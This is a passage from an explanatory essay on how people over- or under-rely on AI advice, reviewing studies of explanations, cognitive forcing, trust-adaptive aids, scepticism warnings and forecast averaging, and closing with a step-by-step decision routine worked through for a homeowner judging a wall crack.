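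Longer explanations can also make people more confident in an AI's answers without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes experiments by Steyvers and colleagues that found this among 301 people who saw explanations of different styles.

Background knowledge seems to help people use explanations well. DHInsights reports a study in which a language model's explanations did not significantly improve physicians' diagnoses but brought their confidence closer to their accuracy. That could help a doctor decide when to ask a colleague, even if neither over-reliance nor under-reliance falls at first.

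How much an explanation helps also depends on the task. Cohen, Feng and Bloch found that explanations written by a language model worked best on logic problems expressed in words. They also found that people's trust, confidence and sense of clarity were poor guides to how well they performed with the AI, so asking users whether they liked an explanation is a poor way to find out if it helped.

People who have to request explanations may fail to ask for useful ones, or may have a motive to avoid them. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as lenders who could consult an AI's predictions of default. They undervalued explanations even when these would have complemented their own information and made their decisions more accurate. When their bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for predictions but avoided explanations that might reveal discrimination against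 some borrowers.

### Deciding first

Besides showing people confidence scores and explanations, a system can make them think about the evidence before they accept an answer. Cognitive forcing does this by interrupting quick decisions, for example by making people answer first or wait before they respond. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) reports that Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found that cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance.

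Answering a question before seeing the AI's advice helps people keep their own evidence in mind. Someone who has already noticed that a crack is wider at the top is less likely to forget it when a chatbot calls the crack harmless. But people may also defend their first answer when it is wrong and the advice is right. Answering first therefore tends to reduce over-reliance but risks increasing under-reliance.

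The risk is probably greatest for people who overestimate their own competence. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* cites an experiment by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju with 249 participants, in which such people tended to reject advice they should have accepted. Writing down the relevant facts instead of a verdict might preserve the evidence without giving the person a position to defend, but these experiments did not test that.

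It is also hard to say how well the other aids work when people read the advice without answering first. Most experiments on reliance ask for a first answer, so an explanation or confidence score might have a different effect without one.

### Adapting help to a person's trust

The same aid can help someone who distrusts an AI and harm someone who trusts it too much. Srinivasan and Thomason tested this by varying the aid people received according to how much they said they trusted the AI. Members of the public answered science questions, and doctors made diagnoses. For each of 30 cases, participants answered alone, saw a simulated AI's advice and confidence score, answered again and learned the correct answer. They then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

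Doctors' trust in the AI predicted which kind of mistake they made next. They accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its right diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise.

When trust fell below 5, the researchers added an explanation that supported the AI's answer, which reduced under-reliance. When trust rose above 8, they added reasons why the answer might be wrong, which reduced over-reliance. Showing either kind of explanation every time helped less, and always showing supporting explanations made the doctors' decisions worse.

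Making people wait ten seconds before they could accept advice reduced over-reliance when trust was high, but showing them a ten-second message that the AI was "thinking" did not reduce under-reliance when trust was low. The AI was not doing any extra thinking, and the message gave people no new reason to believe the answer.

The last experiment used a real model, the small Llama 3.1 from 2024, with 30 people in each group.

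| | Same help throughout | Help adapted to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice rejected when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Wrong advice accepted when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Correct decisions when trust was low or high | 58.4% | 67.8% |

Both errors fell where each was most common, but people did not necessarily get better at telling right advice from wrong. Suppose a distrustful person has a d′ of 1 and accepts only 31% of right advice and 7% of wrong advice. Their error rates, 69% for rejecting right advice and 7% for accepting wrong advice, add up to 76%. If an explanation moves this person to a neutral threshold, they will accept 69% of right advice and 31% of wrong advice, and the total will fall to 62% with no change in d′. The improvement is real, but it comes from correcting an extreme attitude.

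The method would be hard to build into an ordinary chatbot because it depended on people reporting their trust after every case and immediately learning the right answer. When the researchers tried to infer trust from the history of each session, they did poorly at identifying when it was high or low. High trust may also be justified if the AI is much better than the user, in which case reasons for doubt could do harm. A person can still apply the idea without special software by asking for the strongest reason against an answer they are about to accept, or the strongest reason for one they are about to dismiss.

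### Telling people to be sceptical

Warnings are easier to provide than adaptive help, and many chatbots already display one. Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, tested whether such warnings work. Their 131 participants sorted 216 images, either into two types of geometric shape or into real and AI-generated photos. They worked alone first, then with advice from a simulated AI in a later session. The advice was about 90% accurate at the start and end of that session, but its accuracy fell in steps to 45% in the middle.

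Everyone learned that the AI was good but made some errors. One group also learned that human intuition was a useful guide to the AI's mistakes, and was told to stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on it.

Telling participants to be sceptical did not help. The AI improved their ability to sort the images by a d′ of 0.85 with the instruction and 0.89 without it, a difference small enough to be chance. Sceptical participants gained less from right advice, so under-reliance rose a little. They may also have lost slightly less from wrong advice, but that difference was not reliable, so over-reliance fell by a small amount at most.

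People also agreed with the AI about as often with the instruction (77% of cases) as without it (78%). A general warning gives people no way to tell which answers to doubt, and in this experiment the AI's errors were random, so people had no pattern to detect by intuition. A warning about a specific weakness, such as "this system often confuses plaster cracks with damp", might work better because people would know what to check.

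### Departing from advice for a reason

People also make mistakes when they try to compromise with an algorithm. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* (Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong, 2026) found that people tend to average their own forecast with the algorithm's, and that they give the algorithm's forecast about the same weight every time, whether or not they have useful information the algorithm lacks.

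Suppose a shop manager always averages an algorithm's forecast of umbrella sales with their own. One week, the manager knows about an outdoor festival that isn't in the algorithm's data. Another week, the manager just has a feeling that sales will be high.

| | Festival week | Ordinary week |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm's forecast | 100 | 100 |
| Manager's forecast | 140 | 140 |
| Halfway between | 120 | 120 |
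| Actual sales | 140 | 100 |

If the manager compromises, they put out 20 umbrellas in both weeks. They then follow the algorithm too closely in the first week, when they have valuable information, and not closely enough in the second, when they don't. No fixed weight on the algorithm's figure solves this, because the manager should ignore that lower figure in the first week and accept it in the second.

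In an online experiment with demand forecasts for 20 products, this habit increased prediction error by 20% to 61%. Balakrishnan and colleagues then tried two remedies. Showing people which factors the algorithm used, without revealing its calculations, reduced error by 25%. Teaching them to stop averaging, and to depart from the algorithm only because of information it lacked, reduced error by 34%.

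With the second remedy, the manager starts at 100, adds 40 for the festival and adds nothing for the feeling. This should reduce both over-reliance and under-reliance, though the published figures are for total error and do not separate the two. It also guards against correlation neglect, because the manager doesn't count last month's sales again if the algorithm has already used them.

The method works only if people can distinguish new information from a hunch, which is probably easier in an experiment than in a shop. A list of the information the algorithm already has makes the distinction clearer, and chatbot users can ask for one.

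### A routine for one decision

The following steps combine the most useful parts of these aids. Each part has some support, but their combined effect is unknown.

1. **Write down what you know before you read the advice.** Note facts, such as a burst pipe last winter, and avoid committing to a verdict.
2. **Estimate the cost of each mistake.** Consider what would happen if you followed wrong advice and if you rejected right advice.
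3. **Estimate the chance that the advice is wrong.** Use the adviser's record on similar questions if there is one. Count a confidence score only if someone has compared such scores with results.
4. **Make the cheapest check that could expose an error.** Look for a fact you can verify, and give no credit for length or fluency. Stop when the next check would cost more than it is worth.
5. **Compare the two risks.** Follow the advice if the chance that it is wrong × the loss from following it is less than the chance that it is right × the loss from rejecting it. Change the odds only for a specific fact that the adviser lacked, and give the adviser that fact if you can.
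6. **Record how it turned out.** This gives you a better estimate for the third step next time.

Before any checks, the homeowner's expected loss from following the chatbot is 10% × $5,000, or $500. The expected loss from rejecting its advice is 90% × $1,000, or $900, from a needless repair. The homeowner should therefore lean towards waiting, but could also pay a surveyor $250 for an inspection that catches 95% of errors. If no other check has been made, the inspection is worth 95% × $500, or $475.

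The pencil marks cost only $20, so the homeowner tries them first. If the crack hasn't grown after a month, the chance that the chatbot was wrong falls from 10% to about 4%, ignoring false alarms. The surveyor's inspection is now worth about $200, which is less than it costs, so the homeowner can leave the wall alone.
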